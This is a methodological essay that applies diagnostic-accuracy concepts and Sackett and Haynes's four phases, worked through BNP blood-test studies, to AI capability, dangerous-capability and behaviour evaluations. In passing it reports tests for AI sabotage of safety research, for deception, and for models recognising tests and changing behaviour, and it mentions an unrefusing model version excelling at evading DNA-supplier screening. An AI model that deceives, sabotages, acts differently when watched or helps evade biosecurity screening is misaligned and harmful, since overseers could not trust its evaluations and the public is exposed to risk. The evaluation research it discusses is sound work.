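# Sackett and Haynes's four phases of diagnostic research, applied to AI evaluations

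## What a diagnostic test study measures and what an AI evaluation is

A diagnostic test study measures how well a medical test, such as a blood test or a scan, identifies people who have a disease. In 2002, the clinical epidemiologists David Sackett and Brian Haynes sorted these studies into four phases, each with its own question: (1) whether results differ between people known to have the disease and people known not to have it, (2) whether a given result makes the disease more likely, (3) whether the test can tell who has the disease among people whom doctors suspect of having it, and (4) whether patients who take the test fare better than those who don't.

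An AI evaluation is also a test. Evaluators give an AI model a set of tasks or situations, score its output, and want to treat the score as a sign of something beyond those tasks, such as that the model will do useful office work or that it could not help anyone make a weapon. Medical researchers have long had to check whether a test result indicates what it is meant to, and they have a precise vocabulary for doing so.

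### Index test, target condition, reference standard

*STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a checklist for reporting diagnostic test studies, gives the standard definitions. The *index test* is the test under study. The *target condition* is the disease or state it should detect. The *reference standard* is the best available method for establishing whether the condition is present. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a cheap blood test can detect heart dysfunction. The blood test is the index test, heart dysfunction is the target condition, and an ultrasound scan of the heart, read by a specialist, could serve as the reference standard. *Targeted test evaluation* (Korevaar, Gopalakrishna and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual design, in which a series of patients with suspected disease undergo both the index test and the reference standard, and the researchers count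 how often the two agree.

Doctors rarely know a patient's true state for certain, so a diagnostic test study can only measure how well the index test agrees with the reference standard, not with the disease itself, as *The Estimand Framework in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* points out. If the reference standard is a scan that misses mild cases, a blood test that catches them will look worse than it is. Practical limits can also prevent researchers from giving every patient the reference standard. *How to create PICO questions about diagnostic tests* (Luijendijk, 2021) gives the example of a Swedish mammography trial in which only women with a positive mammogram had a biopsy. For everyone else, the researchers relied on cancers found during a year of ordinary care.

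### One table and the measures it yields

The following numbers are invented. A thousand patients with suspected heart dysfunction take the blood test and then have the scan.

| | Dysfunction on the scan | No dysfunction on the scan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood test positive | 180 | 160 | 340 |
| Blood test negative | 20 | 640 | 660 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of true cases who test positive. In the first column, that is 180 of 200, or 90%. *Specificity* is the share of true non-cases who test negative. In the second column, that is 640 of 800, or 80%.

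A patient with a test result wants to know how likely it is to be right, which can be calculated from the rows of the table. The *positive predictive value* is the share of positive results that are true cases, here 180 of 340, or 53%. A patient who tests positive is therefore only slightly more likely than not to have the condition, even though the test catches nine in ten cases. The *negative predictive value* is the share of negative results that are true non-cases, here 640 of 660, or 97%.

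A likelihood ratio combines sensitivity and specificity. *Likelihood ratios* (Parikh, Parikh and colleagues, 2009) defines it as the probability of a given result in someone with the condition divided by the probability of the same result in someone without it. For a positive result that is sensitivity / (1 − specificity), here 0.90 / 0.20 = 4.5. For a negative result it is (1 − sensitivity) / specificity, here 0.10 / 0.80 = 0.125. A ratio of 1 means the result gives no information about whether the person has the condition.

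The ratio is useful for revising a prior estimate. Before the test, 200 of the 1,000 patients have the condition, so the odds are 200 to 800, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.5 gives odds of 1.125 after a positive result. That is a probability of 1.125 / 2.125, or 53%, which is the positive predictive value again. A negative result lowers the probability from 20% to 3%. Parikh and colleagues' rule of thumb is that a ratio above 10 brings a large and often conclusive increase in the likelihood of disease, while one between 2 and 5 brings a small increase.

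Sensitivity on its own means little, because anyone can raise it by moving the *cut-off*, the score at which a result starts to count as positive. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a study of PSA density, the blood level of a prostate protein divided by the size of the prostate, in 2,162 men. For significant prostate cancer, sensitivity was 99.6% and specificity 3% at a cut-off of 0.05, 98% and 16% at 0.08, and 72% and 57% at 0.15. The best cut-off depends on how harmful a missed cancer is compared with a needless biopsy.

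### The same test where the condition is rare

The invented blood test could also be used in a general screening programme, where 2% of people have heart dysfunction instead of the hospital's 20%. If its sensitivity and specificity stay the same, then among 1,000 people screened, 18 of the 20 with the condition test positive. One in five of the other 980 also tests positive, which makes 196 false positives.

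| | 20% have the condition | 2% have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% |
| Specificity | 80% | 80% |
| Likelihood ratio, positive result | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Likelihood ratio, negative result | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Positive predictive value | 53% | 8% |
| Negative predictive value | 97% | 99.7% |

The positive predictive value collapses, since 18 true cases now sit among 214 positive results. The negative predictive value goes up slightly, for the dull reason that nearly everyone is healthy to begin with. The general formula makes the dependence on prevalence (the share of people with the condition) explicit:

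positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The same thing happens with real tests. In the Swedish mammography data, sensitivity was 97.2% and specificity was 95.6%, far better than the invented blood test. But only 0.6% of the women had breast cancer, and Luijendijk reports 413 cancers among 3,439 positive mammograms, a positive predictive value of 12%.

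Holding sensitivity and specificity fixed is a simplification. Monaghan and colleagues treat them as stable for practical purposes, whereas Bossuyt and colleagues consider it well established that they vary between settings. Both positions are defensible, because a change in prevalence alone does not change either figure, but a change in the *spectrum* (the mix of mild, severe and confusable cases) can.

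Some AI developers already report results in these terms. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Anthropic's model Claude assesses each conversation for misuse right after responding. On one model, Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The 78% is a sensitivity, and the stronger classifier is the reference standard, so any errors that classifier makes affect the figure. The proportion of flags that are correct also depends on prevalence. If one conversation in a thousand were harmful (again an invented figure), 100,000 conversations would yield 78 correct flags and 999 false ones, a positive predictive value of about 7%.

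That method classifies conversations. When an evaluation assesses a model instead, the model takes the patient's place, and the evaluation and its score are the index test.

### Three kinds of AI evaluation

A *capability benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and it measures what a model can do. Developers run benchmarks on their own models and publish the results at release in a document called a system card. Universities and other outside groups also run them and maintain public leaderboards. The score is usually the share of tasks that the model got right, but calculating it involves some judgement. For example, in a correction to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic lowered the model's result on BrowseComp, a set of questions that require searching the web, from 86.81% to 86.57%. The company had found 11 problems that the model had solved in unintended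 ways. It removed the leaks and reran those problems, and the model got 8 of the 11 right. People use benchmark scores mainly for comparison, such as when a customer chooses between models or a developer checks a new version against the last.

A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether a model could substantially help someone cause severe harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Developers run these evaluations with specialists in the relevant field, and some bring in outside organisations. The score may be the share of tasks completed or, in an *uplift trial*, the difference in performance between participants randomly given access to a model and participants without it.

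This kind of evaluation differs from the others in the decision behind it. Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) describes tests for "red line" capabilities, which would make a model too risky to store or deploy under the company's existing safeguards. If a model failed the tests, that would be strong evidence that it was not close to having these capabilities. If Anthropic could not show this, it would act as though the model had them. Anthropic has since revised the policy, but its *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, still uses capability thresholds, including one for developing novel biological and chemical weapons and one for automating AI research.

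In diagnostic terms, this is a rule-out test. The serious mistake is a false negative, where a model has the capability but scores low, so the evaluation needs very high sensitivity even if it raises many false alarms. Korevaar and colleagues give a medical parallel in which a first-line test with 99.9% sensitivity and only 30% specificity can still be worth having, because it spares 30% of healthy people further testing and misses one in a thousand sick people.

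A *behaviour test* measures how a model tends to act rather than what it can do. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) frames the question as "Given a specific input, did the model do the right thing?" Companies, governments and universities all run behaviour tests. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) describe UK AI Security Institute tests in which models act as research assistants inside a simulated AI laboratory while testers watch for sabotage of safety research. In an earlier university study, *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) ran 24 models through five benchmarks covering risks such as fraud and harassment. They complained that developers reported capability results in a fairly standard form but each chose its own narrow set of safety tests.

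Behaviour scores often rest on a second model's judgement. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the procedure for one measure in the system card of Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states examines each transcript, and a judge then rates the transcript from 1 to 10 for signs that the model took the situation for a test and let that shape a real choice. Anthropic reports that 43% of transcripts were rated 6 or higher. The 6 is a cut-off, like the one in the PSA example, and a different cut-off would have given a different percentage from the same transcripts.

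Of the three kinds, behaviour tests probably affect the widest range of decisions. Anthropic lists decisions about whether a model is ready to deploy, which safeguards to release with it, and what the next round of safety training should work on.

Who does the testing is changing quickly in late 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, working only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could also veto publication, though it redacted nothing. Five days before that review came out, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was starting to receive access like an employee's. OpenAI followed in November with assessors from four organisations. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers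 worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers consider this far short of what the company had promised. Johnson's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits. Yet there are still no standards for what these evaluators should see or how they should report it, as Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) concedes.

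### From a score to a claim

Better access will help outsiders check how a company arrived at a score, but it does not settle what the score is evidence of. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026), a biochemist, proposes reading AI safety evaluations the way her graduate-school journal club read papers, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims the measurement supports. In her first example, an experiment shows that cells contain less of some protein after a treatment, and the researchers conclude that the treatment suppresses production of the protein. But they measured only the amount, and the cells might be making as much as before and breaking it down faster.

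The same gap exists in AI evaluations. A high score on a multiple-choice benchmark shows that a model can pick the right answer from a list, but not that it can produce the answer unaided. Batalis illustrates the difference by asking readers to name the capital of Laos, first unaided and then with four cities to choose from. Her other example is a dangerous-capability evaluation in biology, in which testers plant errors in published laboratory protocols and ask a model to find them. Success is not direct evidence that the model could help somebody whose own experiment has failed, although the two abilities may well overlap.

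Batalis argues that the broader claim needs its own evidence. She does not regard any of this as a criticism of the evaluations, since no single experiment has to answer every question. A model that finds 90% of the planted errors may or may not help rescue failed experiments. To find out, researchers have to observe people with failed experiments working with models with such scores, and compare the outcomes with the scores.

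## The four questions, followed through one blood test

Researchers can compare test results with outcomes in several ways, and each supports a different claim. In *The architecture of diagnostic research*, Sackett and Haynes (2002) distinguish four of them using a blood test for B-type natriuretic peptide (BNP). BNP is a hormone that the heart's lower chambers, the ventricles, release when excess volume or pressure strains them. BNP levels should therefore be high in people with the target condition, left ventricular dysfunction, in which the chamber that pumps blood around the body is weak.

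### Known patients and healthy controls

The Phase I question is whether test results in patients with the disorder differ from those in normal people. Investigators at a British university hospital measured the precursor of BNP in normal controls and in patients with various combinations of high blood pressure, thickened heart muscle and left ventricular dysfunction. They used convenience samples, meaning whoever was easy to recruit. The medians of the two groups were far apart and the ranges did not overlap. They concluded that they had found "a useful diagnostic aid for left ventricular dysfunction".

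The design could not support that, because everyone in the study was either a known patient or a known healthy person, and no doctor needs a blood test to tell those apart. Sackett and Haynes hold that a Phase I result cannot guide diagnosis at all. It can add to knowledge of how the disease works and justify a harder study. A Phase I study is also quick and fairly cheap, and a negative result saves the expense of the later phases. If BNP had failed to separate the plainly sick from the plainly well, it would have been unlikely to work for anyone in between.

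The Phase II question is whether patients with certain test results are more likely to have the disorder than patients with other results. Phase I starts from the diagnosis and looks at the results, but a doctor has the result and needs the diagnosis. The same data can often answer both questions, but the analysis is different.

Investigators at a Belgian university hospital measured BNP in healthy controls and in three groups of people with coronary artery disease, whose left ventricular dysfunction ranged in severity. From a plot of the individual results, one can pick the cut-off that best separates the patients with severe dysfunction from the controls. Sensitivity and specificity were both high at that cut-off, so BNP looked good both for ruling the condition out and for ruling it in. Sackett and Haynes give a mnemonic for each use. "SnNout" means that when sensitivity is high, a negative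 result rules the condition out, because the test misses almost no cases. "SpPin" means that when specificity is high, a positive result rules the condition in.

The test looked too good because of which people were included. Patients with severe dysfunction are the most likely to have a high BNP, so restricting the cases to them raises sensitivity. Using healthy controls, who are the least likely to have a high BNP, raises specificity. The calculation left out patients with milder dysfunction, who would have been harder to classify. Sackett and Haynes accept such a study as a sign of promise under ideal conditions, and object only when its writers or readers make claims about routine practice.

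### Patients whose doctors suspect the condition

The Phase III question is whether the test distinguishes patients with the disorder from those without it, among patients a doctor could reasonably suspect of having it. British investigators invited local general practitioners to refer patients with suspected heart failure to a clinic. All 126 patients had a BNP measurement and an echocardiogram (an ultrasound scan of the heart), and neither result influenced the reading of the other.

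About a third of the patients had left ventricular dysfunction on the scan. The sensitivity of BNP was 88% and its specificity 34%. Those percentages correspond to a table like this one:

| | Dysfunction on the scan | No dysfunction on the scan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| BNP high | 35 | 57 | 92 |
| BNP normal | 5 | 29 | 34 |
| Total | 40 | 86 | 126 |

The likelihood ratio is (35/40) / (57/86), or 1.3, for a high result and (5/40) / (29/86), or 0.37, for a normal one. Before the test, a patient in this clinic had a 32% chance of having the condition. A high BNP raises that to 38%, which would hardly change what any doctor does next. A normal BNP lowers it to 15%, which is a more useful shift, but five of the 34 patients with a normal result had the condition, so a careful doctor would probably still order the scan. Nearly three quarters of the patients had a high result, which is the less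 informative one.

Sensitivity remained reasonably high here, but specificity fell because two thirds of the people without dysfunction also had a high BNP. These people had symptoms that had already made a general practitioner suspect heart failure, whereas the non-cases in the Phase II comparison were healthy. The investigators concluded that routine BNP measurement was unlikely to improve diagnosis in the community.

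*The accuracy of symptoms, signs and diagnostic tests*, a later systematic review of studies in primary care, is somewhat more favorable to the test. It concludes that a normal BNP helps rule out dysfunction when its probability before the test is intermediate, though an electrocardiogram (a recording of the heart's electrical activity) appears to do about as well. One of the reviewers consulted for a company that makes BNP tests.

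### What can distort a Phase III result

Even with the right patients, a Phase III study can give the wrong figures. Sackett and Haynes set several conditions for trusting it.

The comparison with the reference standard has to be independent, by which they mean that every patient gets the reference standard whatever the index test showed. Suppose the clinic had scanned only the patients with a high BNP. It would have missed the five cases with a normal BNP and calculated a sensitivity of 100%. The comparison also has to be blind in both directions. A cardiologist who knows that a patient's BNP is high may read a borderline scan as abnormal, which would make the two tests agree more often than they should.

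The study should enrol consecutive patients with suspected disease, so that nobody can leave out the difficult cases. The analysis should also include missing and indeterminate results. If the investigators drop every blurred scan and spoiled blood sample, their accuracy figures apply only to the patients who were easy to test.

Investigators who choose the cut-off after seeing the data will naturally put it where the test performs best in those patients. Part of that performance is luck, because the cut-off was fitted to chance features of one sample. The test will do a little or a lot worse when the same cut-off is applied to a second group of patients. To avoid overestimating accuracy, investigators can fix the cut-off beforehand, or treat the first group as a training set and measure accuracy in another. Sackett and Haynes hold that nobody knows the true accuracy of a promising test until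 one or more independent studies have evaluated it.

The same applies when doctors combine several findings into one score. Sackett and Haynes give the example of a study by Wells and colleagues of deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot usually in the leg. The study combined items from the medical history, the physical examination and non-invasive tests, and produced similar results at two centres in Canada and one in Italy. Wells and colleagues still recommended further testing before widespread use.

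### How referral can use up a test

A Phase III study may meet all these conditions and still mislead a doctor elsewhere. The usual explanation is that predictive values change with prevalence. Sackett and Haynes describe a different effect, in which specificity itself changes, and illustrate it with unpublished data from J. Wagner on more than 2,000 patients with suspected appendicitis.

Wagner compared patients in primary care with patients on surgical wards. The index test was tenderness in the lower right abdomen. The reference standard was the pathologist's report if the patient had an operation, and an uneventful recovery if not.

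| | Primary care | Surgical wards |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with appendicitis | 14% | 63% |
| Patients with tenderness | 21% | 82% |
| Specificity of tenderness | 89% | 16% |
| Likelihood ratio, tenderness present | 8 | 1 |
| Likelihood ratio, tenderness absent | 0.2 | 1 |

In primary care this is a good test for something a doctor can do with one hand. On the surgical ward it is worthless.

The percentages are enough to work out how this happened. Of 1,000 patients in primary care, 140 have appendicitis. If 21% of the whole group are tender and specificity is 89%, then about 95 of the 860 patients without appendicitis are tender, and so are about 115 of the 140 with it. Sensitivity is therefore about 82%. If the doctors sent every tender patient to hospital and nobody else, the surgeons would see 115 people with appendicitis and 95 without, all of them tender. Specificity on the ward would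 be zero, because the hospital would never see the 765 patients who had neither appendicitis nor tenderness. Real doctors refer some patients for other reasons, which is why Wagner found 16% and not zero. The same arithmetic gives a sensitivity of about 81% on the wards, almost the same as in primary care, so nearly all the loss is in specificity.

The referring doctors had already used the sign to decide whom to send, so its value had been "used up", as Sackett and Haynes put it. They warn against correcting for this with a formula, because specificity does not always fall from primary care to hospital. The only safe course is to repeat the study among the kind of patients for whom someone claims the test is useful.

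### BNP in the emergency department

The result in the British clinic was disappointing, but other researchers were trying BNP on different patients. *Rapid Measurement of B-Type Natriuretic Peptide in the Emergency Diagnosis* (Maisel, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2002) reports on 1,586 people who came to emergency departments at seven hospitals in the United States, France and Norway with shortness of breath as their main symptom. The target condition was heart failure as the cause of the breathlessness. Identifying the cause matters because treatments for heart failure can harm someone whose real problem is lung disease.

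A bedside kit measured BNP from a blood sample. For the reference standard, two cardiologists later reviewed each patient's records, including scans, response to treatment and what happened in hospital. They did not know the BNP level or the emergency doctor's diagnosis. They attributed the breathlessness to heart failure in 744 patients, or 47%.

| | General practitioners' referrals | Emergency patients |
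|---|---|---|
| Number of patients | 126 | 1,586 |
| Target condition | Left ventricular dysfunction | Breathlessness caused by heart failure |
| Share with the condition | 32% | 47% |
| Sensitivity | 88% | 90% |
| Specificity | 34% | 76% |
| Likelihood ratio, high BNP | 1.3 | 3.8 |
| Likelihood ratio, low BNP | 0.37 | 0.13 |

The emergency figures are for a cut-off of 100 picograms per millilitre. A result above it raised the probability of heart failure from 47% to 79%, and a result below it lowered the probability to 11%. BNP was narrowly the most accurate single predictor that Maisel and colleagues examined, classifying 83% of patients correctly, compared with 81% for an enlarged heart on a chest X-ray. At a cut-off of 50, sensitivity rose to 97%, and only 4% of patients below the cut-off had heart failure.

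Specificity probably held up so much better than in the clinic partly because of the spectrum of patients. Emergency patients with heart failure are usually very ill, and BNP rises with severity, from a mean of 244 in the mildest class to 817 in the most severe. Among those without heart failure, the mean was only 110. Patients with a history of left ventricular dysfunction whose breathlessness had some other cause, such as bronchitis, were harder to distinguish from those with heart failure. Their mean was 346, well above the cut-off, but they made up only 5% of the sample (72 patients). A hospital with many more such patients would get a lower specificity from the same test. The choice of target condition also matters, because a study whose target was dysfunction on a scan could count these patients as cases.

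*B-Type Natriuretic Peptide and Clinical Judgment in Emergency Diagnosis of Heart Failure* (McCullough, Nowak and colleagues, 2002) used the same patients to measure how much BNP adds to a doctor's judgment. The emergency doctors had estimated each patient's probability of heart failure before anyone knew the BNP result. They rarely gave an estimate of 80% or more to a patient without heart failure (96% specificity), but they gave one to only about half of the patients who had it (49% sensitivity). Adding BNP would have raised the share of correct classifications from 74% to 81.5%, though BNP alone reached 81.2%. In the 427 patients about whom the doctors were unsure, BNP classified 74% correctly and missed heart failure in 7%.

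This study meets the Phase III condition on blinding well, but does less well on the others. McCullough and colleagues left out 48 patients for whom the doctor's estimate was missing. They report a specificity of 73% for BNP at the same cut-off where Maisel and colleagues report 76%, and 48 exclusions are too few to account for the gap. The two cardiologists initially disagreed on 11% of the patients, and on 24% at one hospital, so the reference standard was uncertain for some patients. The researchers also derived the cut-off of 100 from the same patients they tested it on. They had planned this in advance, and the figure matched the manufacturer's recommendation, but Sackett and Haynes still expect accuracy to drop when a cut-off chosen this way is tested a second time.

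The test's accuracy did not drop by much. *The utility of B-type natriuretic peptide in the diagnosis of heart failure*, a systematic review of emergency department studies, reports pooled likelihood ratios of 3.4 for a high result and 0.14 for a low one at a cut-off of 100, close to those of the original study. A low BNP makes heart failure unlikely and a very high one makes it likely, but values between 100 and 300 may not help much.

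The manufacturer, Biosite, supplied the kits and some of the money for the original study and managed the technical side of collecting and storing the data. The journal later published a correction naming ten more investigators who had received fees from the company. Biosite's involvement makes the agreement with other studies more valuable.

### Whether tested patients fare better

Accurate results do patients no good unless somebody acts on them and the action helps. The Phase IV question is whether patients who have the test end up healthier than similar patients who do not. Sometimes the answer is obvious, as when a correct diagnosis leads straight to a life-saving treatment. A Phase III study may also give a hint, if its reference standard for ruling out the disease is that the patient stayed well without treatment. But for many tests, especially those meant to catch a disease before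 it causes symptoms, Sackett and Haynes see no alternative to randomising people to be tested or not and following them up.

*Use of B-Type Natriuretic Peptide in the Evaluation and Management* (Mueller, Scholer and colleagues, 2004) reports such a trial of BNP in emergency patients at the University Hospital in Basel. The researchers randomly assigned 452 patients with acute breathlessness to the standard assessment or to one that included a rapid BNP test. Doctors in the BNP group also received guidance on using the result. Below 100, they were to look for causes other than heart failure. Above 500, they were to regard heart failure as the most likely diagnosis and start treatment quickly. In between, they were to use their judgement and perhaps order more tests. The trial therefore evaluated the blood test and this guidance together.

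| | With BNP test | Without BNP test |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to appropriate treatment | 63 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Admitted to hospital | 75% | 85% |
| Needed intensive care | 15% | 24% |
| Median time to discharge | 8 days | 11 days |
| Mean cost of treatment | $5,410 | $7,264 |
| Died within 30 days | 10% | 12% |

All these differences except the one in deaths were statistically significant. The test made care faster and cheaper, but it is less clear whether it made patients healthier. Mueller and colleagues chose time to discharge and cost as their main outcomes and sized the trial to detect a difference of two days in hospital. A trial of 452 people could easily miss a modest effect on deaths, so the similar death rates do not rule one out.

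Later trials were less encouraging. In *Natriuretic peptide testing in EDs for managing acute dyspnea*, Trinquart, Ray and colleagues combined the Basel trial with one each from Canada, the Netherlands and Australia, totaling 2,041 patients. Two of the four trials measured BNP, and two measured a fragment of BNP's precursor. Hospital admissions were about 5% lower with testing, but the confidence interval ran from an 11% reduction to a 1% increase. The apparent reductions in admissions and intensive care came mainly from Basel. In the three trials that reported deaths in hospital, the combined risk of death was practically equal with and without testing. Trinquart and colleagues judged the evidence inconclusive.

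The Australian trial, the largest and most recent of the four, found no significant effect on patients' outcomes or on the use of hospital resources. It used the same two thresholds as Basel, 100 and 500. Its doctors waited up to an hour for a result, compared with 15 minutes in Basel. The delay may have mattered, but so may many other differences between the two hospital systems. The treating doctors in all four trials necessarily knew who had had the test, and Trinquart and colleagues suspect that this influenced when they sent patients home.

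In emergency departments, the Phase III question about BNP has a fairly secure answer, but the Phase IV question remains unsettled. These results are compatible because many patients in the comparison groups will have received the right diagnosis without the test, and an accurate BNP result could change nothing for them.

### Other numberings and other orders

Haynes and You's 2008 book chapter, *The Architecture of Diagnostic Research*, has the same title as the 2002 paper but adds a Phase V question about whether using the test leads to better health outcomes at an acceptable cost. The Basel trial also provides some evidence on cost. Switzerland reimbursed the BNP test at $47, and the mean cost of treatment was $1,854 lower in the group that had it.

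Phase numbers mean different things in different schemes, so readers told that a test has "passed Phase III" need to know which scheme is meant. Phillips's *Towards evidence based medicine for paediatricians* uses three phases and gives the example of a blood marker for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In Phase I, researchers compare children who have a severe bloodstream infection with children in hospital for a routine circumcision. In Phase II, they look for the best cut-off among feverish children on an admissions unit. In Phase III, they check that cut-off in children whose diagnosis is uncertain. Phillips's Phase II already involves the kind of patients that Sackett and Haynes reserve for Phase III. Gluud and Gluud's 2005 scheme also has four phases but puts randomised trials in the third.

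A more serious objection to the whole idea of phases is that tests do not need to develop in a fixed order. Researchers published at least 19 phased schemes for medical tests between 1978 and 2007, many of them modelled on drug development, where a drug has to succeed at one stage before it moves to the next. For medical tests, an accuracy study is not sufficient to show that patients benefit, and it isn't always necessary either. If a new test is better than the existing reference standard, or if no accepted standard exists, sensitivity and specificity are difficult to define, but a randomised trial can still show whether tested patients do better. Conversely, a good accuracy study may make a trial unnecessary when the condition is well defined and has an effective treatment. Developers also change a test after seeing how it performs, and then have to return to questions they thought they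 had answered.

Research on BNP did not go through the phases in order. The Basel trial enrolled its last patient in April 2002, three months before Maisel and colleagues published the large accuracy study, although smaller accuracy studies had come out by then. The poor result among general practitioners' patients also came before the good one in emergency departments.

The objection is a good reason not to use the scheme as a timetable. It is a weaker reason not to use it to sort evidence, because the four questions are different whatever order researchers take them up in. For example, the Basel trial could not have shown that two thirds of general practitioners' patients without dysfunction have a high BNP. Everyone at the British clinic had the test, so the results from there could not have shown whether testing gets people home sooner.

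## Phase I: define the condition and compare known cases with known non-cases

The British investigators in the first BNP study knew which people had a weak left ventricle before they looked at any blood results, because heart dysfunction has an agreed definition and a scan can show it. AI evaluators often skip the equivalent step and go straight from writing tasks to publishing scores. A Phase I study of an AI evaluation must first settle what condition the score is supposed to indicate and which systems would have it.

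Nobody appears to have published work applying Sackett and Haynes's phases to AI evaluations. The phases assigned to AI studies here and below are this report's own interpretation, and the researchers who ran the studies did not classify them this way.

### Stating an evaluation as a diagnostic test

*The Estimand Framework in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* lists what a research team has to specify before its accuracy figures have a definite meaning: the population, the target condition, the index test, the measure of accuracy, and a rule for handling events that interfere with the test. If the team changes any of these, the study answers a different question.

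AI evaluators must also decide what counts as the patient, a choice doctors rarely face. The unit tested may be a model, a model with its safeguards, a single output, or a model together with its user. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, call this unit the evaluated subject. They want evaluators to report its name and version, details of its architecture where possible, and the test conditions, such as the tools available and any limit on the number of queries.

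Here is one way to fill in the choices for three evaluations. Another team could reasonably fill them in differently.

| | Coding benchmark | Virology question set | Deception test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tested | A model with a programmer's usual tools | A model without safeguards | A model as released |
| Target condition | Can do a company's routine programming without someone redoing the work | Can troubleshoot virology experiments as well as a specialist | Tells users things it has good evidence are false, more than very rarely |
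| Index test | Share of tasks where the code passes automatic checks | Share of questions with exactly the right answer | Share of staged conversations that a judge rates as deceptive |
| Reference standard | Senior programmers' review of the model's work on the company's code | Specialists' blind assessment of the model's advice on real failed experiments | Investigators' comparison of the model's statements with its records, in a sample of real use |
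| Cut-off | Score at which the company adopts the model | Score at which the developer adds safeguards | Rate at which the developer delays release |
| Population of use | Models the company might buy | New models nearing release | New versions of the model, when nobody is testing them |

The target condition is the easiest of these to get wrong. If a team defines it as "does well on hard virology questions", the test is correct by definition and there is nothing to study. The condition has to be something a high-scoring model could lack, and no broader than the decision needs. Troubleshooting experiments like a specialist and helping a novice cause serious harm need different reference standards, because a model may be able to do the first without being able to do the second.

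A false statement may be an honest mistake, so a reference standard for deception that only checks whether statements are true will count errors as lies. Investigators also need evidence of what information the model had, such as a log showing that a program failed just before the model reported that it had worked.

### How the unit changes the question

Evaluators can measure a model's knowledge by giving the virology questions to a model that never refuses. Giving the same questions to the released product measures how much of that knowledge a user can get by asking. If the unit is a novice working with the model, evaluators test whether that person can draw out good advice and recognise it. If the unit is a single output, they test whether that answer is dangerous, which is what a filter on conversations has to detect.

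Results can differ greatly between versions of the same model. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes tests of an OpenAI model released to a limited group in June 2026. SecureBio, an organisation that works on preventing pandemics, tested the launch candidate and a version with no learned refusals. On a task that involved getting genetic sequences past DNA suppliers' screening systems, the launch candidate refused outright, while the other version set a new record. OpenAI had also switched off its separate content filters for the assessment, so neither version was quite the product that customers would use.

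A person using an AI model can score lower than the model does alone. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices with access to AI models got 25% on a molecular biology test, while a model on its own got 49%.

Testers sometimes cannot tell which model they are testing. Anthropic released one underlying model in two configurations: Claude Fable 5, with safeguards for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted for a few trusted partners. Fable 5 passed some requests to a weaker model. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, even professional testers could not readily tell which model was answering, and the fallback rate on the ProgramBench benchmark was 100%. A score from that test provides very little evidence of Fable 5's own ability, though it may accurately describe what a customer would get.

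Anthropic faced the same issue with behaviour. In its announcement of the two configurations, it reports a low level of misaligned behaviour, including deception, for Mythos 5, and expects a similar level for Fable 5 because the underlying model is the same. That inference is reasonable for the model but weaker for the product, since some of the product's answers come from a different model.

Evaluators also need a rule for handling refusals, of the kind the estimand framework requires. The framework's example is an invented study of CT scans for lung cancer in which some patients cough and blur the image. For the same patients and scans, sensitivity is 70% if radiologists read the blurred images anyway, 90% if every cough counts as a positive result, and 30% if every cough counts as a negative one.

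Refusals can make an AI evaluation hard to interpret, much as a patient's cough can spoil a scan. In its April 2026 assessment of GPT-5.5, SecureBio notes that an older model, Claude Opus 4, had refused over 90% of the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers especially dangerous pathogens. If refusals count as wrong answers, Opus 4 scores below 10%, compared with about 31% for human experts. If refusals are left out, it scores above GPT-5.5, which got 64.7%. The first score reflects how little help a user would get, and the second rests on the few questions that Opus 4 answered. Neither is suitable for ruling out dangerous knowledge, so a team that wants to do that should test a version that does not refuse.

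### Where to find known cases and non-cases

Once a team has defined the condition, it needs some units that clearly have it and some that clearly do not. For most AI evaluations, the team can get these units from four practical sources.

Human experts and novices are the most obvious known cases and non-cases. If virologists do no better than literature graduates on a virology test, the questions do not require virology. If virologists do much better, the questions require something that virologists have, but a model with the same score may still lack the rest of a virologist's competence. A person who can say why a cell culture died has usually grown many cell cultures, whereas a model may have learned the answer from text alone.

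Researchers can also compare models of very different ability, such as a small model from 2023 and a leading one from 2026. This is easy to do, and a test that cannot separate them is useless for tracking progress. But newer models are better at nearly everything, so the 2026 model would also score higher on a test of chess or French grammar. A better comparison would use two models with the same general ability, one of which had no virology in its training data. If that model did worse on the virology questions and equally well on everything else, the test would be measuring something more specific than general ability.

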